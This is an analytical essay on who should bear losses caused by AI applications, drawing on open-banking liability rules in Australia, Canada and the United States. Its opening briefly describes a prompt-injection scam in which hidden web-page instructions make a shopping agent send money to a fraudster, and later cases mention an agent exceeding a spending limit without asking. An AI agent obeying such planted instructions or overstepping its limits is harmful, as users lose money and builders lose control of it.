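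A fraudster can also scam an AI agent, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page that make the agent send him money. The provider can train the model to ignore such instructions, and the builder can restrict whom the agent pays. Britain's rule might not cover this kind of scam, because it protects consumers whom a fraudster has deceived. Under the regulator's guidance, a payment made by a customer's lawyer or accountant can qualify if the customer personally authorised it. A payment to someone the agent chose itself might not meet that test.

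A fixed split is less suitable for bad advice about refunds or fees, because someone would first have to decide whether the answer was wrong and whether the user lost money by relying on it. Once that was decided, the split could still spare the firms a dispute over their shares.

Fixed shares do not suit serious injuries or discrimination, because these cases vary too much. A small toymaker may also face only one injury claim in its lifetime, so an unfair share would not average out over many claims. The British cap would also be far too low, leaving the family with the £400,000 burn claim £315,000 short.

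The limits of such a scheme would need to be drawn carefully, since firms can move outside them, as fraudsters have done. If the split covered purchases by agents but not recommendations, a builder could have its agent fill the basket and leave the user to place the order. That step might be a useful safeguard if the user checked the order, but it might only help the builder avoid liability if she had learned to approve everything.

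Users would also need some duty of care. Britain's requirement for specific warnings would transfer well. A permanent notice that AI can make mistakes should not disqualify anyone from a refund. But it would be reasonable to refuse a refund to a user who asked for a booking on 14 June and approved one for 14 July after the agent had warned her that the dates differed. The excess would have to be much lower than £100, or it would rule out most claims for everyday shopping.

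## Australia's Consumer Data Right: accreditation, sponsors and protection for data holders

Australia's Consumer Data Right has let people share their bank data with outside firms since July 2020 and their energy data since November 2022. Britain's refund rule divides a loss after it has happened, whereas Australian legislators put more effort into deciding which firms may connect. They also protected banks that share data correctly from claims over what happens to the data afterwards.

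Third-party providers in the scheme can read data but cannot start payments, so the typical harm is a leak or a wrong figure. The scheme does not designate a party to compensate users first. Parliament passed a law in August 2024 that would let providers act for users, but the government decided to improve the existing scheme before writing the rules needed to allow this.

### Three ways to connect

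Suppose a four-person firm in Melbourne wants to build an app that reads users' transactions and helps them apply for a mortgage.

A firm can apply for unrestricted accreditation, which would let it collect data directly from banks. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the competition regulator, assesses the application. The firm needs adequate insurance or a comparable guarantee, though the rules, unlike European law, set no minimum amount. It must have a complaints procedure and belong to an independent service that settles disputes. It must also put a list of security controls in place and support its application with a security certificate or an assurance report, according to Cornwalls' *The “Consumer Data Right (CDR) as a service” for Australian Fintechs* (2021), a law firm article.

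The ACCC must also be satisfied that the firm is fit and proper. The Australian Government's *Competition and Consumer (Consumer Data Right) Rules 2020* (2020) list what the ACCC considers, including serious crimes in the past 10 years, breaches of privacy law, disqualified directors, past insolvency and orders to compensate customers. The ACCC applies the same test to anyone who can significantly affect how the firm manages the data.

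Once accredited, a firm must report to the regulators twice a year and regularly provide evidence that its security still works, according to the Consumer Data Right's official guide, *Legal obligations for data recipients*. It must also keep records of each consent and of how it used the data, along with a video of the process it uses to ask for consent.

Sponsored accreditation costs less. A small firm signs a contract with a sponsor, which must have unrestricted accreditation. The sponsor collects the data from the banks. The ACCC still assesses the firm, but accepts the firm's own security assessment instead of an independent report. The sponsor has to check the firm beforehand and supervise it afterwards.

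The firm can also operate without accreditation as the representative of an accredited firm, known as its principal. The principal decides whether the firm is suitable, and the ACCC only has to add it to the public register. Users deal with the representative and may hardly notice the principal, which collects the data.

| | Unrestricted accreditation | Sponsored accreditation | Representative |
|---|---|---|---|
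| Who assesses the small firm? | ACCC | ACCC and the sponsor | Principal |
| Who collects data from banks? | The firm itself | Sponsor | Principal |
| Who is liable for the small firm's breaches? | The firm itself | The firm itself, and the sponsor if it supervised badly | Principal |

A principal is in breach whenever its representative breaks the required terms, even if it chose the representative carefully. If the Melbourne firm is a representative and leaves 10,000 users' transactions on an unprotected server, its principal faces a penalty, and users have six years to sue the principal for their losses. The principal can try to recover the money under its contract with the representative, but a four-person firm may have little money.

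### The safe harbour in section 56GC

Australia's *Treasury Laws Amendment (Consumer Data Right) Act 2019* added a safe harbour to the Competition and Consumer Act. Under section 56GC, nobody can bring a civil or criminal case against banks or accredited third-party providers for sharing data in good faith and in compliance with the scheme's rules.

For example, suppose a user asks her bank to send a year of transactions to the mortgage app. The bank checks that the firm collecting the data is accredited, asks her to authorise the transfer and sends the correct data. Later, a thief steals the data from the app's servers. She can sue the firm responsible for the app, but not the bank. This seems fair, because the bank had to share the data and doesn't control those servers.

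A bank that relies on section 56GC must produce evidence that it complied, but in a civil case the evidence need only suggest "a reasonable possibility" that it did. A log of the user's authorisation and the check on the firm's accreditation might be enough. The user would then have to prove that the bank broke the rules. The government's reason for making banks produce this evidence, quoted by the scheme's help site, CDR Support, is that a bank knows whether it received a valid consent.

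The 2019 Act also creates a contract between every bank and every accredited third-party provider, in which both agree to follow the binding technical standards. Neither firm has to negotiate it. A similar contract between model providers and accredited builders could, for instance, require providers to notify builders of model changes, and the law could stop providers from removing that duty through their standard terms.

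### When the bank's data is wrong

In 2025 National Australia Bank (NAB) paid penalties over missing or inaccurate credit limits in its responses to four requests. According to the ACCC's *National Australia Bank pays $751,200 in penalties for alleged breaches*, the problem affected several financial technology firms, including some that make tools for mortgage brokers. NAB corrected the data. Paying the penalties was not an admission that it had broken the rules, and no court had to decide whether section 56GC protected the bank.

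The wording of the Consumer Data Right's protection for data holders suggests that a bank acting in good faith might still lose that protection. A bank must take reasonable steps to make sure the data it shares is accurate, up to date and complete. If it honestly sends a wrong credit limit after careless checks, it has acted in good faith but has not complied with the rules, so it should lose the protection.

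Suppose a bank reports a user's credit card limit as A$20,000 instead of A$2,000. A lender assumes that she could borrow the full amount and would have to repay 3 per cent of it each month. It therefore allows for repayments of A$600 instead of A$60 and rejects her application. She takes another loan that costs A$1,500 a year more. (These figures are invented.)

| What happened | Does section 56GC protect the bank? |
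|---|---|
| The bank sent correct data on a valid request, and the app leaked it | Yes |
| The bank sent data without her authorisation | No |
| The bank sent the wrong limit because it had never tested its data | Probably not |
| The bank tested its data properly, but a rare fault changed the limit | Probably |

In the last case, the user may have to bear the loss herself. A scheme that protects careful firms from liability therefore needs a separate source of money to compensate users for losses that are nobody's fault.

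A reader of CDR Support asked what incentive banks have to publish accurate fees if the law protects them from liability, and received no published answer. The best answer is that the protection depends on following the rules, and the ACCC can penalise a bank that breaks them, as it has done several times. InvestorDaily's *Aussie bank pays penalty for alleged breach of open banking rules* covers the first such penalty, and the ACCC's *HSBC pays penalties for alleged breaches of Consumer Data Right rules* describes another case of wrong data.

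| Bank | Alleged failure | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of Queensland | Started sharing data more than five months late | A$133,200 |
| HSBC | Incomplete mortgage rates and wrong card balances | A$33,000 |
| NAB | Missing or wrong credit limits | A$751,200 |
| Commonwealth Bank | No data sharing for some business accounts | A$792,000 |

These penalties are small for large banks, and they do not compensate users. The ACCC's *Commonwealth Bank pays penalties and offers redress for alleged breaches* describes a better outcome, in which the bank also agreed to make goodwill payments to eligible business customers, pay more to those who could show further losses, and compensate affected third-party providers.

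The ACCC (2026) also publishes a list of known faults in banks' data sharing, which third-party providers can consult. A public list of models' known faults would be at least as useful to application builders. For example, a toymaker could check whether a model's safeguards weaken in long conversations before using it in a teddy bear.

### How many firms and people take part

In April 2021 the scheme had only nine accredited third-party providers, three of them active. Cornwalls cites an industry estimate that applying could cost up to A$250,000. The ACCC estimated that setting up data storage cost another A$50,000 to A$70,000. The government introduced the sponsored and representative routes later that year.

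By March 2025 there were 39 accredited firms and 160 representatives, according to *Pro-competition market enabling infrastructure* (2025), a conference paper from the Australian Treasury. Most firms receiving data had therefore never gone through accreditation themselves.

Use was low at first but has grown quickly. The Treasury paper reports 226,000 users in the first half of 2024, and the ACCC counted more than 530,000 in the second half. Cyber Daily, citing the ACCC, reports more than 1.3 million in July 2026, or roughly one Australian in twenty. *Open banking hits record use as NextGen loan applications surge 234%* (Martin, 2026) reports that one in ten loan applications made through NextGen, a lending platform, now uses open banking data.

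The government announced a "reset" of the scheme in August 2024. The Australian Treasury's *Consumer Data Right expansion deliver better deal* attributes the reset to high compliance costs and limited uptake. New rules that year simplified consent, for example by letting an app preselect all the necessary choices. Further rules, described in the Australian Treasury's *Explanatory Statement* (2025), extended the scheme to non-bank lenders and reduced the range of data that firms must share. According to Mallesons' *Loan behold non-bank lenders to join the Consumer Data Right*, at least 35 new data holders will join as a result. The largest had to start sharing customers' data on 9 November 2026.

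Other proposals would change who has to share data and who can receive it. The Adviser's *Proposed open banking reforms spark industry backlash* describes a Treasury plan to exempt about 55 small banks from sharing data. The 22 banks still covered hold about 98 per cent of the market. Another plan would let users send their data to any third party they choose. This would help small firms that cannot find a principal, but it could let data reach firms that nobody has checked.

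### Did strict entry rules keep use low?

An application cost of A$250,000 must have deterred some firms, and with nine accredited firms, users had little choice. The growth in representatives after 2021 is further evidence that many firms wanted the data but did not want to pay for accreditation.

The rules on handling data also deterred firms. *Pro-competition market enabling infrastructure* concedes that protecting the data has reduced its use. Online lenders, for example, found that the protections made the data impractical to use, a problem that cheaper accreditation would not have solved.

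Firms could also get the same data without joining the scheme, because screen scraping, in which a firm reads an account using the customer's password, remained legal. InnovationAus' *Consumer data right ‘reset’ to reduce compliance costs, lift uptake* reports that the 2024 reset gave the Treasury another year to advise on a ban. Firms that could scrape had little reason to pay for accreditation. Tightening the rules for one route can push firms towards a cheaper, riskier route if it is left open.

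Users also had reasons to stay away. Jevglevskaja and Buckley (2022), in *The Consumer Data Right*, found that few people knew about the scheme and argued that banking was a poor place to start. Changing banks takes much more work than changing a phone plan, which a user can do with a few clicks, and it gives her current bank a chance to win her back with a better offer. According to Martin's report, the biggest remaining hurdle is that users abandon the consent process.

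Strict entry rules probably held the scheme back in its first two years. They are a weaker explanation for low use after that, because small firms could then become representatives. The number of users rose nearly sixfold between early 2024 and July 2026, while the government changed the rules on consent and data much more than the entry criteria. Nobody has separated the effects of these causes, so this judgement is based on timing.

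### Who could sponsor a small AI builder?

Australia's rules already divide responsibility in one kind of AI application. Suppose the Melbourne firm has its own accreditation and sends users' transactions to a rented model, which sorts them into categories such as rent and food. The model provider is an outsourced supplier, and the firm must have a written contract requiring it to protect the data and delete it on request. If the provider breaks those terms, the firm is in breach too. If the firm rents the model through a cloud reseller, it is responsible for how both the reseller and the provider handle the data.

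This gives users one firm to hold responsible, but it is a heavy burden for a four-person business that cannot inspect a large model provider. A sponsor scheme would instead make a larger firm responsible for the small builder.

Model providers could do part of this job well, because they can cut off a builder's access, may see its requests and usually have the money to pay claims. But they have little reason to volunteer. An Australian principal can sell small firms access to data that they could otherwise collect only with their own accreditation. A model provider already sells access to small builders without taking responsibility for them. It would become a sponsor only if the law stopped it from supplying unaccredited builders of risky products directly.

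The debate before Australia introduced sponsors supports this view. Cornwalls reports that some prospective sponsors accepted liability for small firms, while a large accounting platform objected. Cornwalls suggests that accounting platforms were less willing because they already received most of their data directly from banks under private agreements.

A model provider would also be an awkward sponsor for a builder that uses several models. Under the Australian rules, a representative can have only one principal. If OpenAI were responsible for a bear that could switch to Mistral's model, OpenAI would have to take responsibility for a competitor's product or forbid the switch.

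A cloud reseller that offers models from several companies would avoid some of this difficulty, and it may also host the builder's software. App stores see the finished product and its users' complaints, and can stop selling it. But they do not see the builder's instructions to the model, and they cannot control a bear sold in a toy shop.

A specialist company would probably be the best sponsor for a small toymaker. It could choose the model, run the filters for children, keep the logs, buy insurance and test each toy before it goes on sale. Cornwalls describes a comparable service in which the sponsor supplies the technical systems and the small firm puts its own brand on them. If the specialist served 25 toymakers and its accreditation cost A$250,000, each toymaker would have to pay A$10,000, plus the cost of testing its own toy. The specialist would still need a right of recourse against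 the model provider, or it would have to pay for faults in the model.

### Which products would need full accreditation?

A sponsor can reduce a risk only if it can see the problem and act on it. That ability is a better basis for choosing a route than the builder's size.

| Product | Suitable route | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe app | No accreditation | Serious losses are unlikely |
| Shopping agent with a low daily spending limit | Sponsored accreditation | The builder can pay most claims itself |
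| Small company's talking toy | Representative of a specialist | Injuries can be serious, and the specialist can control the conversations |
| Agent that manages users' savings | Full accreditation | Losses can be large, and much of the risk is in the builder's own systems |
| Tool that ranks job applicants for many employers | Full accreditation | One fault can affect thousands of people |

A large toymaker could apply for full accreditation instead of using a specialist. For smaller ones, a proposal from a 2020 Australian consultation might help. It would have let a small firm work with sensitive data only inside an accredited firm's secure systems, without taking copies. Similarly, a small toymaker could be allowed to use a model only through the specialist's filters, which it could not switch off.

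However, the Australian criteria would not be enough for AI products. They cover whether a firm is honest, keeps data secure and can compensate users, but not whether its product gives safe answers. FoloToy might have met all of them and still sold a toy bear that told children where to find knives. A regulator or sponsor would also need to test the product, and retest it when the builder changed the model.

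The number of builders is another difficulty. Australia's accredited firms have about four representatives each, while a large model provider may have hundreds of thousands of customers. Checking 100,000 builders at A$1,000 each would cost A$100 million. If only 2,000 made high-risk products, checking just those more thoroughly, at A$5,000 each, would cost A$10 million. Someone would still have to identify them, and some builders would describe their products inaccurately to avoid the fee.

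### Should model providers get a safe harbour?

In the United States, a model provider can add to its legal risk by reviewing a customer's toy and suggesting improvements. A law that protected any provider that confirmed the builder's accreditation, switched on the required filters and kept the required logs would remove that added risk. This could encourage providers to look more closely at what their customers build.

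The case for protecting model providers is weaker than the case for protecting banks, though. Unlike a bank, a model provider can refuse a customer. A model also generates the answer that may cause the harm, whereas a bank passes on facts about the user's account. NAB's case is the closer comparison, because the fault was in what the bank supplied.

A safe harbour can also lead a firm to do only what the rules require. Suppose the required checks cost a provider A$10,000 a year and prevent A$60,000 of losses. Extra training to keep the model's safeguards working in long conversations costs A$20,000 and prevents another A$50,000, but the rules do not require it. A further A$10,000 of losses is unavoidable. The table covers only the provider's precautions, and the figures are again invented.

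| Rule for the provider | Precautions it takes | Losses that remain | Losses plus precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never liable | None | A$120,000 | A$120,000 |
| Not liable if it makes the required checks | Checks | A$60,000 | A$70,000 |
| Same protection, except for faults in the model | Checks and training | A$10,000 | A$40,000 |
| Always liable | Checks and training | A$10,000 | A$40,000 |

Complete protection would improve on a system in which the provider bears almost no liability, because the provider would at least make the checks. But that protection would remove the provider's financial reason to do the training. A safe harbour that excluded faults in the model would lead to the same precautions as full liability, while protecting the provider from claims over a builder's own mistakes.

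Its weakness is that someone would have to decide whether the model or the builder was at fault, and many disputes would be about that question. Legislators could reduce these disputes by updating the required checks as new faults became known. For example, if the rules required a test of half-hour conversations, a provider that skipped it would lose all protection.

A safe harbour also has no value to a firm that would not be liable anyway. As long as standard terms let providers pass nearly all their losses to builders, few providers would pay for extra checks to gain protection they barely need. Legislators would have to increase providers' liability before an exemption from it could serve as a reward.

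The provider should also have to prove more than an Australian bank, which only has to show a reasonable possibility that it complied. A provider could meet that standard with a record of the builder's accreditation and a setting that turned on the child filter. The burned child's family would then have to prove that the filter was not running during the conversation, using logs that the provider or the toymaker holds. To be protected from the family's claim, the provider should have to prove that the filter was working that day.

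## Canada and the United States: liability fixed by statute or left to contracts

Canada and the United States differ on who pays when shared bank data is stolen. Canada's new law makes each firm liable for the data in its control, so that "liability flows with the data", as officials put it. American law requires the bank to refund its customer after an unauthorised payment, but whether the bank can recover the money from the firm that lost the data depends on contracts.

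The Government of Canada's *Consumer-Driven Banking Act* (2026) received royal assent on 26 March 2026, but its liability sections were not yet in force in late May. They depend on regulations, which the government published in draft in June (Canada Gazette's *Consumer-Driven Banking Regulations* (2026)). According to EconoTimes' *Canada Assigns FDX, OBSI Roles in Consumer-Driven Banking*, the regulations were still proposals on 20 November and the government had not set a launch date. Sandle (2026), in *Q&A*, also describes the launch as still to come. The Bank of Canada, which will supervise the scheme, is taking comments on its draft accreditation guidance until 8 December. No final regulations appear to have been published by early December, so some of the details below may change. At first, third-party providers will be able to read data but not start payments.

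### When responsibility passes to the receiving firm

Under section 104 of the Act, a firm must safeguard the consumer data within its control. If a breach of its security safeguards leads to unauthorised access, and a user loses money as a direct result, the firm is liable to that user. The section does not mention carelessness, so this looks close to strict liability. A court could still read "breach" to mean that the firm failed to maintain a safeguard, not just that a thief got past one.

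The draft regulations then divide liability between the two firms according to the step at which the problem occurred.

| Step | Liable firm |
|---|---|
| Asking the user for consent | Third-party provider |
| Sending the request for data | Third-party provider |
| Receiving the request and checking the user's identity | Bank |
| Preparing and sending the data | Bank |
| Receiving the data | Third-party provider |

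Responsibility passes from the bank to the third-party provider somewhere between the last two steps. If a thief intercepts the data in transit, the bank may say it had already sent the data, and the provider may say it had not yet received it. The draft makes each firm liable "to the extent" that the problem relates to its steps, so a court could divide the loss.

The bank remains responsible for protecting its own copy of the data after sharing it, while the third-party provider becomes responsible for a second copy. If the user's transactions then turn up for sale online, someone has to work out whose copy leaked, and the contents may help. A bank need not share transactions more than 24 months old, so a stolen file going back ten years probably came from the bank. A file that combines accounts at four banks probably came from an app.

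The wording leaves a larger gap around stored data. Section 104 covers breaches that occur "in the course of the sharing of data", and the Act defines sharing as providing or receiving data. If a thief breaks into an app's servers eight months after the data arrived, its operator could argue that the sharing was over. Storage probably counts, because the draft regulations require firms to encrypt and back up stored data, and it would be odd to impose those duties and then exempt the thefts they are meant to prevent. But the government also describes the regulations as limited to the act of sharing, so the final version should make clear whether storage is covered.

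### What the user is protected from

Under section 103, the user is not liable for a direct financial loss from the misuse of her shared data unless she was grossly negligent in protecting her login details. (Quebec's equivalent is "gross fault".) As in EU law, a thief's use of her login does not by itself prove gross negligence. Once she reports her details lost or stolen, she is not liable for later losses from their misuse unless the firm proves that she contributed to the misuse.

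Section 104 of the Act makes a firm pay only for direct financial loss, though the firm must also warn users about a breach that creates a real risk of humiliation, identity theft or losing a job. If a leak reveals a user's payments to an addiction clinic and her employer dismisses her, the firm has to warn her about the leak, but she may have to rely on other laws for compensation.

Under the Act, an app that hires another company to store or move users' data is still treated as controlling that data and remains liable to the user. Companies that manage consent, check identities or move data for others will need their own accreditation. However, McCarthy Tétrault's *Canada’s Consumer-Driven Banking Framework Takes Shape with Draft Regulations* (2026) points out that the required security safeguards do not apply to them directly. The firm that hires them has to impose data protection by contract,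 and its recourse against them also depends on that contract.

The Canadian Bankers Association objects that sections 92 and 93 blur the line between the bank's job and the third-party provider's. The provider obtains the user's consent, but the bank must confirm how long that consent is valid, and may have to ask the provider to renew it. Suppose a user agrees to share her data for three months, the provider tells the bank she agreed to twelve, and a thief steals data that the bank sent in month five. The provider misstated the consent, and the bank failed to catch the mistake. The draft regulations narrow the problem by listing when a bank must ask for a renewal, but they do not say how to divide such a loss. McCarthy Tétrault expects disputes over overlapping failures like this one, and advises firms to keep logs that show where a problem arose.

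### Entry, insurance and complaints

The largest banks will have to take part. Other banks and credit unions can apply through a simplified procedure, because regulators already check their security. A start-up faces more conditions. It needs a place of business in Canada, confirmation from an independent expert that its safeguards are in place, and a policy for regularly checking the character of the people in charge. It also must have insurance or a guarantee "sufficient to cover its risks" in managing the data.

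Unlike the European rules, the draft sets no formula or minimum amount for insurance. This avoids the unreasonably low figures that the European formula gives for firms that read accounts, but it leaves start-ups unsure what the Bank of Canada will accept. Companies that only provide outsourced services need no insurance under the draft.

An application costs C$2,500. A firm with assets under C$1 billion then pays the Bank of Canada at least C$10,000 a year, on top of what it spends on insurance and the security check. The wait could be a bigger obstacle than the fees. The finance minister has 60 days to decide whether to review an applicant on national security grounds and another 180 to carry out the review, and can extend both periods, so a start-up could wait eight months or more before serving its first customer.

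Before sharing data, the bank and the third-party provider must each check that the other is on the public register and that no suspension prevents the exchange. The Government of Canada also forbids them to charge for sharing data and, subject to the regulations, to impose conditions on each other. A bank therefore can't make access depend on the third-party provider's promise to cover the bank's losses.

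A user who loses money complains to a firm in the scheme, which has 56 days to deal with the complaint. The firm must record what it did and any compensation it paid, and keep the record for at least five years. It may not call its own complaints staff an "ombudsperson" or anything else that suggests independence. If the user is still unhappy, she can go to the Ombudsman for Banking Services and Investments, an independent body that the government designated for this role in November 2026. The Ombudsman investigates and recommends an outcome, free of charge to the user.

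This is slower than getting a refund in Europe or Britain. The Act does not specify who pays first or set a deadline for paying, and she may be left waiting if the firm refuses to follow a recommendation. But she does not need a lawyer, and someone other than the two firms examines their evidence.

That evidence may be hard to use in court. Firms must investigate every breach and report its root causes to the Bank of Canada, and these reports would be very useful to a user who sued. But the draft regulations bar most parties from using the bank's supervisory correspondence in civil proceedings, and a breach report may well count as such correspondence. This bar gives firms less reason to hide their mistakes from the supervisor. The rule would be fairer to users if it protected a firm's analysis of a breach but not the underlying logs.

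### What American law settles and what it leaves open

Under Regulation E, which implements a 1978 federal law, American banks must refund most unauthorised electronic payments. The customer's share of the loss depends mainly on how quickly she reports the theft.

Suppose a thief steals a user's online banking login. He takes $300 in the first two business days after she learns of the theft and $600 in the following week.

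| When she tells her bank | Most she can lose | Bank bears at least |
|---|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning of the theft | $50 of the $300 | $250 |
| The following week | $500 of the $900 | $400 |
| More than 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing the theft | $500, plus later payments that a prompt report would have stopped | The rest |

Carelessness does not raise these limits. A customer who writes her PIN on her card has the same protection as anyone else, whereas a European or Canadian user might lose hers through gross negligence. The bank has to prove that a disputed payment was authorised. It normally has 10 business days to investigate, or up to 45 days, and sometimes longer, if it provisionally credits her account.

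Regulation E therefore determines who pays first, but it generally gives the bank no right to recover the money from a data aggregator, a company that collects bank data and passes it on to apps. If a thief steals logins from an aggregator and empties accounts, the banks must refund their customers. Banks complain that they end up paying for another firm's poor security, and the complaint seems right where they have no contract with the aggregator. A bank could sue for negligence, but it would have to prove where the thief got each login.

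In October 2024, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule under section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 law that gives people a right to their financial data. The rule required banks to share data free of charge with third-party providers that a customer had authorised, but let them refuse access over genuine security risks. The bureau declined to divide liability among the firms, reasoning that existing law, payment network rules and private contracts already did so.

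The bureau had some reason to leave liability to contracts. Section 1033 does not mention liability, so a court might have struck down any division the bureau imposed. But the rule would have weakened those contracts, because a third-party provider with a right to free access has less reason to accept a bank's terms on who pays for a breach.

Kentucky's Forcht Bank and two trade groups sued on the day the bureau issued the rule. In May 2025 the bureau, under new leadership, asked the court to strike down the rule, but in July it decided to rewrite it instead. In October 2025 the court barred the bureau from enforcing the 2024 version until it had finished the rewrite.

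Berry (2026) reported on 5 August that the Trump administration was reviewing a new proposal (*What we know about the CFPB's forthcoming open-banking rule*). *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that the bureau was moving to lift the ban on fees. Experts told Berry that either banks or financial technology firms would sue, depending on how the proposal handled fees (*CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle*, 2026). No final replacement appears to have been issued by early December 2026, so the 2024 rule formally remains in place, and contracts still govern most of the relationship between banks and aggregators.

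### What banks and aggregators agree

A large bank usually signs a contract with an aggregator, which has its own contracts with the apps it supplies. This saves the bank from negotiating with thousands of apps, but the bank may have no direct claim against an app that leaks data. The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks, published a model contract in 2019 for firms to adapt.

These contracts typically require the aggregator to meet security standards, submit to checks and report breaches promptly. The aggregator also indemnifies the bank against losses from data it holds, often up to a cap, and carries insurance to cover this. The signed contracts are generally confidential, so outsiders cannot compare the caps or find out how often banks recover anything.

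Fees show how much depends on bargaining power. In July 2025 JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, told aggregators it would start charging them for data they had been getting free. Plaid, the best-known aggregator, could not simply switch to other banks, because JPMorgan's customers expected their apps to work with their existing accounts. In September Plaid signed a new agreement that included fees. By November JPMorgan had deals with the aggregators behind more than 95 per cent of the data requests on its systems, at lower prices than it had first proposed.

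JPMorgan argued that running a secure system costs money and that companies that profit from it should contribute. This is reasonable, but an access fee doesn't measure the risk an aggregator creates. An aggregator that encrypts everything could pay as much per request as one that leaves files unprotected.

### One breach under both systems

Suppose a thief copies the names, birth dates and recent transactions of 20,000 users from a budgeting app's servers. He uses these details to answer a bank's security questions, reset the online banking passwords of 1,000 users and take $900 from each. All 1,000 notice and tell the bank the next day. The total loss is $900,000, in Canadian or US dollars depending on the country.

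In Canada, assume that the Act and the draft regulations are in force. The app has $200,000 of its own and $500,000 of insurance, which it needed for accreditation. In the United States, assume that the app also has $200,000 but no insurance. It gets its data from an aggregator, which has promised to cover the bank's losses up to $500,000 and can claim against the app in turn. (These figures and terms are invented.)

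| | Canada | United States |
|---|---|---|
| App and its insurer | $700,000 | $200,000 |
| Aggregator | None involved | $300,000 |
| Bank | $0 | $350,000 |
| Users | $0 | Up to $50,000 |
| Loss with no clear payer | $200,000 | $0 |

The American users get their money back from the bank, less at most $50 each, whether or not the app can pay. The bank pays out $850,000 and recovers $500,000 from the aggregator, which recovers $200,000 from the app. Without its contract with the aggregator, the bank might have recovered nothing.

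In Canada, the app owes the users their full loss but runs out of money. Under section 103, the users should not bear the loss, but section 104 does not require another firm to pay in the app's place. Canada's separate payment rules might require the bank to refund them, but the Act itself does not settle the matter. The app pays more than its American counterpart only because Canadian law required it to buy insurance.

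The Canadian result also depends on whether either of two arguments by the app succeeds. The app might argue that the theft occurred after the sharing had ended. It might also argue, with some force, that the loss did not arise "directly" from the leak, because the bank let a stranger reset passwords using facts that many other companies hold. The draft's division of liability would be little help here, since resetting a password is not a step in sharing data. A court would have to look to other law to decide what the bank owed.

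If the thief had instead taken out a loan in a user's name, Regulation E would not help the user, because no payment would have left her account. The Canadian Act could still make the app pay for any direct financial loss.

### From control of data to control of a model

A similar rule for AI applications could make each firm liable for the part it controls.

| What failed | Who controls it | Is the answer clear? |
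|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | Builder | Usually |
| Fine-tuning | Builder picks the examples, provider runs the process | No |
| Tools, such as search or payment functions that the model can use | Whichever firm built and runs the tool | Usually |
| Monitoring | Both, with different information | No |
| The model itself | Provider | Only if the fault appears without the builder's changes |

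The rule works well for instructions, such as a travel agency's standing instruction that every booking is refundable. It also works for many tools, such as the built-in search function that some model providers run on their own servers. If that function leaks a user's passport number to another website, the provider should pay, because the builder could only switch the function on or off.

Responsibility for tools is harder to divide when the model decides how to use them. Suppose a builder instructs its booking agent to ask the user before spending more than $500, and the agent buys an $800 flight without asking. The provider controls how reliably the model follows instructions, but the builder controls the payment tool and could have programmed it to reject any unconfirmed order over $500.

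If the agent handles 10,000 such orders a year and fails to ask once in 2,000, it makes five unwanted purchases, costing $4,000. The builder can block all five with a few lines of code, while the provider may be unable to bring the error rate to zero. The builder should bear this loss because a properly built limit would work even when the model failed to follow an instruction. The provider's share would be larger if it had also sold the payment tool or promised that the model would always ask.

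Both firms can monitor an application, but they have different information. A provider can see the same attack on hundreds of customers' applications, while a builder knows, for example, that its users are six years old. The builder may also have chosen a setting that prevents the provider from keeping conversations. If liability depended on which firm was actually monitoring, both would have a reason to stop. Liability should instead depend on which firm could have spotted the problem at reasonable cost with the information it had, or would have had if it had not chosen to discard it.

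If a law followed the Australian rules and treated the model provider as an outsourced supplier, the builder would remain liable to users for everything the model did. To hold each firm liable for what it controls, a law would have to treat the model provider as a participant with its own duties, as the Canadian Act treats a bank.

The Government of Canada also excluded "derived data" from the Act, meaning data that a firm has made significantly more useful or valuable by enhancing it. A bank must share a user's transactions, but not its estimate of how likely she is to repay a loan. A model's answer is much more like that estimate than like a list of transactions, because the model combines what it learned in training with the builder's instructions and the user's question. Canada's principle therefore does not have to deal with outputs that several firms helped produce, which are the usual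 case in AI.

An independent complaints body could help with those cases. The traveller who lost £800 on a chatbot's advice would send it her copy of the conversation, and it would ask the agency and the model provider for their logs. It could build expertise that small-claims courts lack and publish its reasoning so that later disputes settle sooner. Its decisions should bind the firms when losses are small. It would also need a right to obtain logs from a model provider that had never dealt with the user.

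### What American contracts suggest about leaving it to the firms

The case for contracts is stronger than their critics sometimes admit. The bureau estimates that at least 100 million American consumers had authorised a third party to access their accounts before the 2024 rule. The firms had also written detailed security terms without waiting for Congress to legislate. Canada began its review of open banking in 2018 and still has no working scheme, and about nine million Canadians share data through screen scraping. The Act bans scraping, but the government has not set a date for the ban to take effect.

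Contracts also stayed in place while the bureau wrote the 2024 rule, attacked it in court and began again. A company that planned its business around the rule would have wasted much of that work. A statute is harder to reverse than an agency's regulation, which is a reason to put the main division of liability for AI in the statute itself.

But the American contracts work as well as they do partly because Regulation E already requires banks to refund their customers. This gives banks a strong reason to demand indemnities, insurance and security checks from aggregators. If the negotiation goes badly, the bank or the aggregator loses money, but the customer still gets her refund. Users of AI applications generally have no such guarantee, and may go unpaid if the builder is bankrupt.

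Another worry is that contracts can protect the firm with more bargaining power even when that firm could have prevented the loss. JPMorgan uses its bargaining power to recover money that the law requires it to pay. A large model provider has no comparable duty to refund users, yet its standard terms still require the builder to indemnify it.

Small firms rarely find it worthwhile to fight such terms. Suppose a fault in a model costs each of 100 builders $1,000 a year, and the provider could fix it for $20,000. The fix would save the builders a total of $100,000 a year. But none would spend $5,000 on a lawyer to negotiate over a $1,000 loss, and the provider has little reason to offer better terms to a customer that accepts the standard ones. An aggregator solves part of this problem for apps by negotiating with a bank on behalf of all of them. A cloud reseller could do the same for AI builders,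 if the builders could hold the reseller to the terms it obtained.

Separate contracts also lead to inconsistent terms. *Open Banking*, a briefing from the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, lists a lack of standardisation among the barriers to wider use. Liability terms also lack standardisation, and firms keep them secret. To find out whether model providers ever compensate builders for faulty models, legislators would have to require providers to report it.

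A law could guarantee the user's refund and a right of recourse that standard terms could not remove, and leave the firms to negotiate prices, audits, security and overall caps above a legal minimum. Canada's ban on charges and conditions would go too far for AI, because a model costs money to run and its provider sometimes has good reason to refuse a customer.

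## Payments and AI outputs compared, with one claim worked through each scheme

Payment laws usually name a firm that must refund the user before anyone settles who was at fault, but the data-sharing laws of Australia and Canada, product liability law and model providers' contracts do not. The table gives the answers to the four questions from the first section for each scheme.

| Scheme | Who may connect? | Who pays the user first? | Who bears the final loss? | Who must prove what? |
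|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model API contracts | Anyone the provider accepts | Nobody named | Mostly the builder | Builder must show that the provider broke the contract |
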